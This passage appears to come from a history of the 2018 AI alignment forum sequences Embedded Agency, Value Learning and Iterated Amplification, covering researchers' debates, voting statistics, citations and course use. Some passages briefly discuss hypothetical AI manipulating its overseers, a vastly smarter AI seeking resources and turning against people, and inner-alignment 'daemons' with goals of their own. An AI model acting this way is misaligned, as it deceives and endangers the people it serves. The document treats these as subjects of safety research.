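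Demski disliked the essay and thought it attacked a straw man. In a review, he wrote that his and MIRI's views were closer to the comparison with fitness. But he argued that biologists still want to understand fitness, and that the theory of evolution explains a great deal about animals even though it can't predict any one of them exactly. He compared MIRI to a group of biologists hoping to discover evolution while critics told them they didn't need to.

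Shah replied that people can build less on an inexact theory than on an exact one, because its errors accumulate with each layer. A programmer who writes *x + y* in Python can ignore the circuits that do the adding, because the answer is practically always right. Engineers can therefore add layer upon layer until they have a search engine, which nobody could design by thinking about individual logic gates. An inexact theory can still help with things directly related to it. For example, someone who understands evolution can see why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But Shah thought MIRI's theories could make AI safe only by first changing how people do machine learning, and that this was too indirect for an inexact theory. He suggested that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, rather than how evolution selects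 for fitness.

Several people objected. One pointed out that theories of liberty and of management are very inexact, yet people have used them to set up governments and run better companies. Shah answered that governments and companies are only one step away from those theories. Vanessa Kosoy, who later developed infra-Bayesianism, compared AI safety to cryptography. Designers now justify many different codes with a few mathematical conjectures, though in the 1960s someone might have called the field too messy for theory to be much use. Demski also said that a safety argument doesn't need exact predictions and can depend, as in computer security, on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system that developers actually build, and he doubted that a theory of rational agents could supply them.

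#### Where they had misunderstood one another

Some of the disagreement arose because Demski wrote about fitness for most of his review, then switched to evolution in his final comparison. Shah was still thinking of fitness when he replied, and he corrected his reply after others pointed out that the theory of evolution includes precise mathematics.

Ngo found a deeper misunderstanding. He had thought that MIRI wanted to know how intelligence works, but Demski's review convinced him that MIRI wanted to know what intelligence is. Similarly, people can learn how electricity behaves in a circuit, through voltage, current and resistance, before they know that it is a flow of electrons. Ngo restated his objection more carefully. He doubted that anyone could find out what intelligence is by studying its most extreme form, because a concept can make sense even if its extreme form does not. Animals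 can be more or less fit, for example, but "perfect fitness" may mean nothing. Demski partly agreed, but said that MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality and was trying to make it more realistic. He pointed out that logical induction and Embedded Agency are largely about agents with limits.

By the end, Shah and Demski had found that they really disagreed about whether any theory of rationality could be exact enough to build on in layers. Shah guessed that none could, and Demski agreed that this was the right question. Both doubted that a theory would arrive soon enough to affect real AI systems, so they agreed about timing more than they had expected. Demski worked on one anyway because he was even more pessimistic about doing without it.

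Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can be reasonable. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 5% chance of a good theory arriving in time, and that with it, people would have a 90% chance of building safe AI. One thinks people already have a 60% chance without the theory, so she expects work on it to add 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.6), or 1.5 percentage points. The other thinks the chance without it is only 5%, so he expects work on it to add 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.05), or about 4.3 points. If she expects the same effort on existing systems to add three points, and he expects it to add one, she should work on existing systems and he should work on the theory, even though they agree about the theory.

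In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), riceissa (the username of Issa Rice) tried to sort out the whole debate. HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for a body of research that includes its decision theory. Rice found three possible reasons for making it the top priority:

- it could make researchers less confused about reasoning, even without an exact theory
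- it could produce a theory exact enough for people to build a safe agent from the ground up
- it could produce a theory that predicts how any agent will behave, including one that somebody else has trained

Rice thought MIRI's researchers mostly had the first two in mind, and that some critics might have been arguing against the third. The comments only partly supported this. Bensinger agreed that the first two were roughly right, and doubted that anyone would have a theory of all agents while advanced AI was still new. But the researcher John Wentworth said he was working towards exactly such a theory. Ngo supported the aim of reducing confusion, but wanted researchers to use more cognitive science and less mathematics and logic. Shah also saw value in some work to reduce confusion, such as clearing up the idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, because that idea is directly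 about AI.

Rice also wrote the argument as a logical formula, which shows how closely the research programmes compete. Each of the three reasons supports making MIRI's work the top priority only if approaches based on machine learning, such as amplification, are unpromising. Someone who expects amplification to succeed can therefore reject the argument without taking a view on rationality. In 2022, Rice turned the post into a paper with David Manheim, who had written the paper on Goodhart's law with Garrabrant. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* calls MIRI's approach one of the most ambitious and controversial in AI safety.

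Ngo later wrote that his position had shifted dramatically over several years, and that he now basically endorsed a view very close to the one he had called realism about rationality.

### Should an AI know about people?

Garrabrant and Shah argued directly in February 2021, in an online conversation that Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality moderated. It grew out of a 2019 post about building advanced AI that doesn't use models of humans. According to the announcement, *Scott and Rohin doublecrux on AI with human models* (2021), Garrabrant had written the post and Shah had disagreed with it in the comments, but Garrabrant said he had ranted to a colleague, Ramana Kumar, who then wrote it. MIRI's Bensinger published the transcript that August.

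In Bensinger's *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), Garrabrant says that most plans for AI safety resemble either Christiano's amplification or the assistance games that Stuart Russell's group studies at CHAI. Both rely on people to guide the AI, so both may teach it a lot about people, and he finds it plausible that this is a mistake. Developers might be able to look inside an AI that isn't supposed to think about people and notice when it starts to. If the AI has to think about people to do its job, they would need to tell helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones, which he expects to be far harder.

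Shah thought that how much an AI learns about people depends more on its task than on the source of its training. An AI that does physics might learn little about people even if people train it by amplification, while one that sells things will have to learn a great deal. Garrabrant pointed out that in amplification, people judge how the system reaches an answer as well as the answer itself, and these judgements reveal how people think, whatever the subject. Shah said he hadn't appreciated this before. He guessed, using figures he admitted were made up, that judging the process might lead a physics system to learn ten times as much about people, but a marketing system only about 1% more.

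They still disagreed about what to do. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore AI that works on science and engineering without modelling people. He accepted that this approach had its own danger, since developers might have to let a system discover for itself how to reason, and might then find its reasoning hard to understand. But this danger was different from manipulation, so he thought it was worth finding out whether either could be reduced.

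Shah agreed that an AI without human models might be the safer choice if it was only somewhat smarter than people. He was much more worried about one that was vastly smarter. It might want more resources, learn about people because they were in its way, and turn against them, whereas a system trained by amplification might really be trying to help. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on AI without human models forever, since human values have to get into the future somehow. Shah also thought amplification was more than a hundred times as likely as AI without human models to work as part of an overall plan.

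Both traced this to how much they trusted people to oversee an AI. Shah was generally hopeful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he had estimated, very roughly, a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further help from people concerned about the long-term future. Garrabrant didn't think he had a plan that was likely to work, so he was looking for options whose risks nobody yet understood, in case one turned out to be better. He said he was mainly doing science and would rather other people made the plans. He also called amplification one of the best plans he had seen. His disagreement with Christiano's programme was therefore milder than their different starting points might suggest, and milder than Yudkowsky's.

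### Finding the disagreements

Keeping the sequences separate helped readers understand each position in full. Demski and Garrabrant could explain why embedded agents are confusing without defending the subject against Christiano, and Christiano could describe a training scheme without first settling what an agent is. Newcomers could also see from the tables of contents that the writers cared about different things.

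But readers could easily have missed what the authors thought of one another's work, because little of it was in the sequences themselves. The main exception is Shah's argument about coherence, which appeared in his own sequence and criticised a view common at MIRI. Garrabrant explained how his work differed from other alignment research in a comment, and only because a reader asked. Shah also compared Christiano's approach with value learning in a comment. Habryka thought the comparison might deserve its own post, and Shah said he hoped to write something longer. Yudkowsky's critique of amplification and Ngo's essay were not in any of the three sequences.

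This made it harder to follow the arguments, and probably harder to take part in them. Ngo later said that a couple of times he had criticised MIRI's work and then found that his criticism didn't address people's reasons for doing it. He put this down partly to the lack of a clear statement of MIRI's position, which critics had to work out for themselves before they could answer it. Embedded Agency was the most accessible account of that research, but it deliberately left out the case for why the research mattered. Rice had to piece that case together in 2020 from comments, blog posts and MIRI's own updates. Garrabrant, Christiano and Shah could have saved readers much of that effort with a fourth, much shorter piece in which they each explained why they weren't working on the other two programmes.

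## How did readers on the forum receive them?

Readers liked Embedded Agency best. They argued most over one post from each of the other two sequences, and said almost nothing about the post in which Christiano set out amplification. This is based on votes, comments and reviews, mostly from LessWrong.

### Votes and comments

People have kept voting since 2018, so a karma total is only accurate for a particular date. The figures below come from three lists on LessWrong and are given with the date each list was saved, though a few may be older.

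| Post | Sequence | Karma | Comments | List saved on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded Agents (drawn) | Embedded Agency | 222 | 41 | 19 December 2025 |
| Embedded Agency (full text) | Embedded Agency | 184 | 17 | 19 December 2025 |
| Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior | Value Learning | 140 | 69 | 10 June 2026 |
| The easy goal inference problem is still hard | Value Learning | 71 | 20 | 10 June 2026 |
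| Clarifying "AI Alignment" | Iterated Amplification | 68 | 84 | 10 June 2026 |
| Iterated Distillation and Amplification | Iterated Amplification | 47 | 14 | 24 April 2025 |
| Benign model-free RL | Iterated Amplification | 15 | 1 | 24 April 2025 |

Small differences in karma mean little. Another copy of LessWrong's archive lists the full text of Embedded Agency at 209 points instead of 184, and because karma depends on the voters' standing, the difference may come from fairly few people. But the sequences also differ overall, with a median of 44 points for the 16 dated posts in Value Learning and about 30 for the 18 posts from Christiano's sequence on the 2025 list.

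"Benign model-free RL" has the most surprising count, a single comment, since Christiano presents it on his contents page as the post that describes iterated amplification itself. It came out on 2 December 2018. Shah's post on coherence arguments came out the next day and drew 69 comments, though LessWrong estimates that each post takes seven minutes to read.

Readers seem to have wanted to understand Christiano's idea of amplification, but they gave most of their votes to other people's accounts of it. Of the four descriptions of the scheme in the sequence, Cotra's has 47 points and Stuhlmüller's has 45, while the notice of the 2018 paper has 29 and Christiano's own outline has 15. Posts from outside the sequence scored higher. On the same list, Alex Zhu's FAQ has 128 points and 74 comments, Yudkowsky's critique has 124 points and 54 comments, and Chi Nguyen's long explanation from 2020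 has 120 points and 20 comments.

### Why the response was so uneven

Nobody seems to have asked readers why they voted as they did, but the figures and comments make some explanations more plausible than others.

The difficulty of the sequences probably affected how readers received them. Readers need to know about reinforcement learning, and that "model-free" systems learn without building a model of their surroundings, to understand even the title "Benign model-free RL". By contrast, someone who had read Embedded Agency as research for a novel called it "pretty easy to follow" without any technical background.

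The drawings helped too. One person who nominated *Embedded Agents* for LessWrong's yearly review praised it as a rare experiment in presentation and said the site should try more. Another of Demski's illustrated posts, about a mathematician who can't be misled by selectively chosen proofs, was the only one of the review's 75 posts that nobody voted against.

Members of the Alignment Forum may have cared less about the drawings. In March 2026, the full text of Demski and Garrabrant's sequence had 54 points on the forum's separate tally and the drawn opening had 46, whereas the opening scored higher on LessWrong. The eight-point difference is small, though, and the full text contains the whole sequence. The opening chapter also had the advantage of appearing on launch day. "Robust Delegation", a later chapter with the same kind of drawings, has only 118 points on LessWrong.

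Two reprinted posts did much better the second time, even though regular readers may have seen them before. The two October 2017 versions of Armstrong's "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever" have 16 points and 3 points, while the version in *Value Learning* has 53 points and 27 comments. Habryka's March 2018 link to Cotra's explanation of amplification got 20 points and no comments, but the same explanation got 47 points and 14 comments as part of *Iterated Amplification*. LessWrong may have had more readers by late 2018, but the sequences probably also brought old posts to people who had missed them, which was one of the reasons for making the sequences.

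The number of comments depends instead on how easily readers can disagree. "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" takes three minutes to read and has 84 comments, more than its number of points, while no post from the sequence on the 2025 list has more than 30. Anyone who works on alignment is likely to have an opinion about what the word should mean, but objecting to an outline of a training scheme takes more preparation. Shah's coherence post similarly has more than a quarter of all the comments on the 16 Value Learning posts. A high count therefore shows that a post started an argument, and many of the commenters thought the author was wrong.

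### What reviewers thought at the time

In his newsletter a week after the launch, Shah called "Embedded Agents" a great summary and strongly recommended reading all of it. He had an interest in the launch, since he was compiling one of the sequences, and said he would otherwise have highlighted every post from all three. He summarised the first Value Learning posts without giving an opinion.

Shah was more doubtful about the next chapters of Embedded Agency, though he introduced his remarks as "Ramblings about topics I haven't thought about much". On decision theory, he suspected that people use rough models of cause and effect to reason about actions they won't take, and that no single answer is correct. For example, two people may disagree about what would happen if a country legalised drugs because one assumes that public opinion has changed first and the other doesn't. He recognised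 that such models wouldn't solve most of MIRI's decision problems, but thought they might be enough to make good decisions in the real world.

The chapter on world-models troubled him more, because he couldn't see even an approximate way to handle an agent whose hypotheses are all false. For decision theory, he could at least think of rough solutions that didn't obviously fail as systems became more capable. He was most comfortable with robust delegation, which was close to his own work on the relationship between a person and an AI.

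Larks, a pseudonymous writer who assesses AI safety organisations every year for potential donors, reviewed Embedded Agency and Value Learning in December 2018, when Value Learning was still coming out. Larks found Embedded Agency a very intuitive explanation of the problems MIRI works on, but thought it contained little for anyone who had already worked through MIRI's harder material. Larks also thought Value Learning was a nice introduction, but that the material so far was mostly not new.

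Larks didn't assess Iterated Amplification as a sequence, but did review several works connected with it. Larks thought the 2018 paper was excellent and clearly very important, though an example with a real person in the loop would have made it clearer. Despite reading the field's output for a whole year, Larks wasn't sure what Christiano's work on security amplification added to his other writing, and put this down to not having followed Christiano's posts closely enough.

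Praise for a sequence didn't necessarily lead to donations to the organization behind it. MIRI had announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private. Larks, who had donated to MIRI for years, stopped because there was too little published work to judge, and gave to CHAI instead for the quality and volume of its research as a whole.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported in *Announcement* that Embedded Agency shared first place in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, earning its authors $7,500. The other first prize went to Alexander Turner for work on impact measures, a subject without a launch sequence. Christiano paid for the prize, so his money rewarded a research programme quite different from his own.

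The competition drew only ten entries in five and a half months, and researchers had to submit their own work, so little can be concluded about the other two sequences from their absence from the list of winners. This was the last round because the number of entries had fallen each time. Some commenters had been put off because the winners seemed to be established researchers who would have done the work anyway.

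### The 2018 Review

LessWrong's team worried that karma rewards whatever is popular in the moment. More than a year after the launch, it held the *2018 Review*, in which it asked users to decide which posts from 2018 had lasted. Users made 207 nominations and wrote 120 reviews, then voted on 75 posts, 20 of them about AI. Each voter had 500 points to distribute, and each extra unit of strength in a vote took more points than the one before.

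"Embedded Agents" ranked first. Shah's coherence post ranked twelfth overall and fifth among the AI posts. No post from Iterated Amplification reached the top 15, but Zhu's FAQ on Christiano's research ranked seventh among the AI posts.

Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and the median post received 17 votes. The team estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points in a post's score could move it about ten places, so Shah's post could have finished anywhere from second to twenty-second. The team thought it very unlikely that the posts at the very top would have ended up much lower. One voter used 465 points to cast a vote of −30 against Ngo's essay on realism about rationality, which the team estimated may have lowered it by 20 places or more. In his own review on the Alignment Forum, Ngo wrote that it had been important for something like the essay to exist, but that it was no longer "fit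 for purpose".

The team also made two technical mistakes. For the first half of the voting period, the site listed posts with the fewest nominations first instead of shuffling them, and 15–30% more people voted on those near the top of the page. The software also deducted too little from voters' budgets for negative votes, which the team later corrected for those who had gone over. The team believed both effects were small. The listing order can hardly explain the success of "Embedded Agents", which had several nominations and so wasn't listed near the top.

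Votes in the Review agreed only loosely with karma. One user calculated a correlation of 0.355, where 1 would be perfect agreement, or 0.425 without a post that voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it. The two measures rose together up to about 150 karma, but the relationship was much less clear above that. A commenter saw this as weak evidence that very popular posts attract votes because they are already popular. Others suggested that people voted on the posts they had read, and were more likely to have read popular ones.

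A member of LessWrong's team had a different worry, that voters had ranked posts more by prestige than by truth or usefulness. The clearest sign was the unpopular author's post, which scored −140 even though its main claim seemed basically true to the team member. The team member suggested asking separate questions next time, such as whether a post's ideas seemed important and whether its reasoning was sound. In 2020 voters could give each post only a single score, which could mean any of these things.

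That limits what we can conclude about Embedded Agency from the first-place finish. About one eligible user in seven voted, and the voters were committed enough to the site to judge dozens of old posts. They clearly valued "Embedded Agents" and still remembered it a year later. But they weren't checking proofs or testing whether the problems in it matter for real AI systems, so the ranking doesn't establish whether Löb's theorem is relevant to AI safety.

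Someone asked in the comments whether forum members would have chosen the same AI posts, and the team published a separate ranking based on members' votes. The team singled out the rise of "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?" into the top ten overall. In that post, Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain something with goals of its own, which is close to Demski and Garrabrant's worry about mesa-optimizers. So members rated Christiano's work highly, but this post was a short open question from outside his sequence.

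#### Why Christiano's sequence may have done badly

The Review's design may also have hurt Iterated Amplification, because people nominated individual posts. In *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review*, Ben Pace, one of the forum's developers, listed "Rohin's sequence" and "Paul's sequence" among the year's best alignment writing. He picked out only one post from the two sequences, "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", because he mostly felt poorly placed to nominate alignment writing and hoped others would. He later added that alignment posts with no lesson for human reasoning didn't need to go through this review, and that the team would probably find another way to review them and make them into books.

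This would favour a post like "Embedded Agents", which can stand for its whole sequence because it introduces all four problems. Shah's coherence post makes a complete argument by itself, but Christiano's case for amplification is spread over many posts, none of them an obvious choice. The site lists reviews for only one post from each sequence, and for Iterated Amplification that post is "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", which doesn't describe the scheme. A reviewer of an unrelated series on LessWrong also regretted that the Review had considered only posts and not whole sequences.

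### What readers said in their reviews

People who praised Embedded Agency mostly praised it as an explanation. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum called it the "friendliest explanation" of MIRI's research agenda. One person who nominated *Embedded Agents* said the sequence was "the first time I felt I understood MIRI's research". Another was glad to have the basic intuitions in writing because they didn't know the formal work well enough to find them there.

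Some of them also endorsed the research itself. One nominator said the sequence was the first writing on alignment they had read that seemed to address the right questions, and liked its ambition of understanding agents as well as people understand refrigerators. Another said its terms had become part of their basic intellectual toolkit. But people who nominate a post want it to do well, so these comments are better evidence of why supporters liked the sequence than of how many readers agreed with them.

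Daniel Filan, who reviewed Shah's coherence post, thought its main argument was true and that Shah had proved it in the first section, but he was less sure about the title. He thought coherence also includes refusing to hand over unlimited money for nothing, and that an agent that refuses is already somewhat goal-directed. He still thought the post was important because it limits the arguments people can properly use to justify alarm about goal-directed AI.

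Shah reviewed the post himself and agreed with Filan about why it mattered. He had expected the point to be obvious once somebody made it. A year later, he was "somewhat sad" that it was still important, because he didn't think the community really believed it yet.

Shah also played a large part in the reception of "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'". Pace wrote that Shah's comment was the best part of the post and that he wasn't sure how to nominate a comment. In a late review, Shah stood by his comment and supported including the post. He had found another reason to like Christiano's definition: it seemed to generalise the assistance games that his colleagues at CHAI studied.

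Readers who valued the discussion of amplification tended to mention the arguments about it. One reviewer on the Alignment Forum thought Yudkowsky's critique was perhaps the first real conversation about Christiano's work they had seen between two people who deeply disagreed. The reviewer also learned a lot from Zhu's FAQ, partly because Yudkowsky continued the argument in its comments.

### The printed collection

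LessWrong used the Review to help choose posts for a printed collection of the best writing from 2018, and opened pre-orders on 1 December 2020. The vote guided the selection, but a high rank didn't guarantee inclusion. When the results came out, one user had argued that a book made no sense when so few people had voted, and doubted that many people beyond the voters would want a copy. Someone later replied that the team had sold 1,000 copies, and said they were surprised too.

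## How have papers and courses used them?

Papers usually mention Embedded Agency and Iterated Amplification briefly, as examples of a problem or an approach. Courses have kept a few readings from each sequence, but no entire sequence. Value Learning is the hardest to trace, because it has no paper version and teachers credit its reprinted posts to their original authors.

### What there is to cite

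In February 2019, Demski and Garrabrant posted a paper version of Embedded Agency on arXiv, where researchers share work without waiting for a journal. In the abstract, they call it an informal survey of obstacles. In February 2026, dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, still listed it only as a preprint.

For Iterated Amplification, researchers usually cite the 2018 paper that reports an experiment with five puzzles. Christiano and colleagues submitted it on 19 October 2018, ten days before the forum opened, so someone who cites it may never have seen the forum. The sequence also covers subjects that the experiment didn't, such as security amplification.

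Nobody seems to have written a paper version of Value Learning. Researchers can cite Armstrong's paper with Mindermann for his argument, but they have to cite a web page for Shah's argument about coherence.

This makes citation counts a poor way to compare the three sequences. Scholarly indexes mainly track papers, so they may miss citations of forum posts. Even for Embedded Agency, citations might be split among the paper, the full text on the forum and the drawn version.

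Summary figures leave out even more. MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, gives Demski an h-index of 9, which means nine of his publications have at least nine citations each. If one of those nine had 900 citations, his h-index would still be 9. MATS also introduces him as "best known for Embedded Agency", which can't be inferred from his h-index.

Writers on the forum often credit web pages. Of the 51 works on Demski and Garrabrant's reading list, 23 are blog posts, forum posts or Arbital articles, so an index that ignored web pages would miss nearly half the list. Only 13 appeared in books, journals, or conference or workshop proceedings, and most of the rest are preprints and technical reports.

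A work's format can also affect who gets credit for an idea. In the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, a reading list for newcomers, Ngo calls *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, 2019) "the original presentation of the inner alignment problem". Embedded Agency had described the same problem in November 2018, under the heading "subsystem alignment". Yudkowsky had written about much the same worry on Arbital in 2016, under the earlier name "optimization daemons".

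Hubinger and his co-authors didn't take the idea from the sequence, though. Garrabrant was one of them, and he and Demski had cited the paper when it was still a draft called "The Inner Alignment Problem". The two works were developed together, and the paper covers the subject at much greater length. But a reader relying on citations would conclude that the sequence contributed little.

Some uses of the sequences don't appear in citations. On 30 January 2019, before Demski and Garrabrant's sequence existed as a paper, Adrià Garriga Alonso led a two-hour session on embedded agency in Cambridge University's engineering department. He described its importance cautiously, writing that some people considered the theory key to solving certain problems in AI safety.

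### What other researchers did with the ideas

The early work most similar to Iterated Amplification came from DeepMind, three weeks after the forum opened. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued for recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge tasks too complex to judge alone.

Leike and colleagues wanted their method to be "economical", meaning that an aligned system should cost no more and perform no worse than an unaligned one. Christiano wanted amplification to be competitive for the same reason.

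They stated two assumptions, and each faces an objection from the sequences or from later work on amplification. The first is that a machine can learn its user's intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people manage this with one another, and that machine learning had already coped with fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Armstrong's problem remains, because feedback is more behaviour that the machine has to interpret. But Leike and colleagues wanted what they called a minimal viable product rather than a complete account of human values. It should be good enough to show that each new system was better aligned than the last.

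The second assumption is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues noticed an exception when the answer is only yes or no, because a person who can't work out the answer can't check it either. They suggested also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with. Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported obfuscated arguments, which show that this remedy also has limits.

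One argument by Leike and colleagues also overlaps oddly with Shah's work. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they imagined collecting every history in which the agent behaves as its user would like. Every few steps, the agent gets a reward if its history so far belongs to the collection, and otherwise gets nothing. An agent that maximizes its reward will then behave well.

Shah published almost the same construction two weeks later, for his twitching robot. He used it to argue that a utility function can fit any behaviour and so reveals very little, whereas Leike and colleagues had used it to argue that their aim was at least possible. Both arguments are sound, but neither helps a designer, who can't write down the collection of histories and still has to learn from people which ones belong in it.

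#### Did reward modelling come from amplification?

While developing the method in this paper, Leike's team understood Christiano's amplification to be something quite different. When a LessWrong reader asked how the two approaches were related, Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure" and that other people seemed to struggle with Christiano's agenda as well. He found Cotra's explanation and the 2018 paper the clearest accounts, but he didn't know how they fitted into the agenda as a whole.

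In one version of his answer, Leike listed debate, factored cognition, recursive reward modelling and even AlphaGo as kinds of amplification, and said it wasn't obvious to him what didn't count. Christiano replied in the same thread that iterated amplification was a very general framework that could combine many methods of amplification and distillation. Recursive reward modelling fits the framework, but he understood that Leike's team had reached it mostly on its own.

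Christiano said that debate doesn't obviously fit. But he and Geoffrey Irving thought that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail, so research on one was useful for the other. Christiano also corrected the idea that amplification needs a person in the loop. He thought it reasonably likely that developers would start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead.

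The exchange makes Christiano's influence difficult to measure, since a later method that resembles amplification may have drawn heavily on his work or not at all. He expected developers to train systems this way even if nobody read his work, because it was the most natural way to use existing techniques, and he noted that AlphaGo Zero had appeared around the same time. He said he had introduced the concept as a tool for analysis, not to claim the idea as his own. He now thought it had been naive to expect people to separate the two purposes, and he hoped he hadn't made it harder for others to get credit.

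#### Theory and toy problems

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) cited Embedded Agency and the amplification paper in the same sentence, among works that confronted the central difficulty of supervising superhuman systems but had been "restricted to primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems". The list also included work on debate, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and a paper on reward modelling by Leike, who co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

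The description is fair. Christiano and colleagues had tested amplification on puzzles with known answers, and Demski and Garrabrant had run no experiments. But a single list hides that Christiano had a method someone could test on harder problems, while Demski and Garrabrant were still trying to state theirs. LessWrong's wiki similarly credits Demski and Garrabrant with the "canonical explanation" of embedded agency and adds that the subject isn't a fully formalised research agenda. An experimenter can easily cite such a work as a statement of the problem, but will find little in it to build on.

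Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), who published the finished paper at a leading machine-learning conference, wanted something they could test at once. They let a small model play the part of the human supervisor and a large model play the superhuman system:

1. The small model learns a task from correct answers.
2. It labels new examples, making some mistakes.
3. The large model learns from those labels.
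4. The researchers compare the result with the same large model trained on correct answers.

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large one would get 80% right after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 70% right after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. In the experiments, large models consistently did better than the small models whose labels they were trained on, but this simple training left much of their ability unused.

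Christiano addresses the same problem by making the supervisor stronger. Burns and colleagues tested how well a student model could learn from a weak supervisor that had no help, because the student may already be able to do the task and need only a rough indication of what is intended. The two ideas are compatible, and a supervisor needs less help when its student generalises better.

### Publishing without peer review

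Most of the sequences' posts never went to a journal, where independent experts would have reviewed them before publication. In its 2021 FAQ, the forum's team said that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to increase discussion, but that a well-designed forum was now more promising. People could publish at once, rate one another's work and link to it easily. The team called the ratings a distributed form of "peer review" and hoped the forum would become the field's archive and library.

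The forum's gatekeepers mostly judge people rather than manuscripts. Members can post immediately without review, even if their argument is weak. To become a member, it isn't enough to do alignment research professionally; the team usually wants several existing members to be excited about the applicant's work. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work, but even strong submissions have to wait for a reviewer to decide, within a few days, whether they belong on the forum.

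Leike's exchange with Christiano shows what the forum does well. A reader asked a basic question about a new paper and got answers from its first author and from the person whose work had confused him. An anonymous referee couldn't have done that, and a journal's readers would not have seen the discussion.

But authors can ignore comments. Under the opening chapter of Embedded Agency, one reader was surprised that Demski and Garrabrant hadn't cited Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, including how to reason about what would have happened otherwise. This is a typical referee's request, and a reasonable one, since much of the sequence is about how an agent should think about actions it won't take. Their reading list still has nothing by Pearl, even after the 2020 revision. Ngo later included an introduction to Pearl's methods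 in his optional readings on agent foundations, because a wide range of work in that field depends on them. He also described Garrabrant's finite factored sets as an attempt to supersede Pearl's framework.

A referee might have made Demski and Garrabrant explain the omission and asked for a proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Wyeth looked for such a proof years later and couldn't find one. Forum readers did catch other problems, and Thornley's criticism of coherence theorems was itself a forum post. But forum readers choose what to read, and they almost ignored the post in which Christiano set out amplification. A journal would have guaranteed it two or three careful readers.

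In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues used computers to analyse alignment writing from papers and websites. They found that the field was growing fast and that several subfields were developing in parallel, each with its own prominent researchers, recurring topics and ways of communicating. Researchers published in many kinds of media to share ideas quickly, which Kirchner and colleagues thought made the field hard for young researchers to enter. The forum was meant to help with this problem by giving newcomers one place to start.

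Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues were more critical in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into a community whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

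A newcomer could learn the subject from the forum's reading list, post there, compete for a prize that Christiano funded, and later vote on other people's work. The launch sequences were involved in almost all of these activities. Shared training makes discussion easier, but the people who review an argument may have learned the same assumptions from the same posts. Shah's sequence is a partial counterexample, since it was one of the forum's three introductions and criticized a common assumption about goal-directed AI.

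### From the forum's reading list to courses

Authors and readers began teaching from the sequences soon after they came out. In May 2019, three months after the last dated post in Value Learning, Shah answered questions about the sequence for the AI Safety Reading Group, which posts its sessions online. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019) announced the recording.

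The forum's FAQ reached people who had no group to join. One reader who found it in late 2021 began with the drawn version of Embedded Agency because it was first in the FAQ's list of four introductory texts. They found it a confusing introduction to alignment, although they later came to appreciate it, and they didn't realize at first that there was anything important to read beyond the four texts. They asked the team to add links to courses, and someone on the team offered to use a replacement paragraph if anyone would write one.

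This is only one person's experience, as the reader admitted, but it reflects a real difference between Embedded Agency and an introductory course. Demski and Garrabrant left out the case for why the problems they describe matter to AI safety, which a beginner is likely to want first.

AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course the reader recommended, supplied that case before it introduced any solutions. Its organisers put participants into groups of four to six, who met for an hour and a half each week with someone to lead the discussion. They didn't need to know any machine learning, whereas Shah and Christiano had both expected some from their readers. In the version that Ngo compiled around the end of 2022, the first three weeks covered advanced AI, how it might acquire bad goals, and how that might end in catastrophe. Only then did participants reach material from the launch sequences:

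| Sequence | Required reading | Optional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Value Learning | Christiano's post on the easy goal inference problem (10 minutes) | Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* |
| Iterated Amplification | The 2018 paper (35 minutes) and part of Ought's account of factored cognition (20 minutes) | Christiano on HCH, Cotra's explanation |
| Embedded Agency | The opening chapter (15 minutes) | None of the later chapters |

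Ngo estimated that the required readings in the table take 80 minutes of the course's total of just under 11 hours, which excludes an optional week on machine learning and one paper that participants chose for themselves. Amplification got the most attention of the three sequences. Ngo gave a full week to breaking up tasks to improve supervision, and called methods of this kind the most prominent research directions in technical AGI safety. He cautioned that they had less experimental support than ordinary training from human feedback, but thought there were stronger reasons to believe they might work for much more capable systems.

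None of the required readings was by Shah, although he wrote most of Value Learning. Ngo listed the post on goal inference as a 2015 piece by Christiano, so participants had no reason to connect it with a sequence. Shah had used the post as a step towards giving up on a complete account of human values, whereas Ngo used it to suggest that learning from human feedback wouldn't be enough, which led to the following week's readings on amplification and debate.

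Ngo turned other parts of the sequences into exercises. He asked participants to read Armstrong's post and explain why learning people's goals ever works in practice. He also asked them why even a perfect version of HCH might not be aligned. For discussion, he quoted Christiano's definition of alignment and asked whether "what H wants" meant what people say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection. He then asked how the definition could apply to a group of people. These are good teaching questions because researchers had argued about similar ones in the comments on the original posts.

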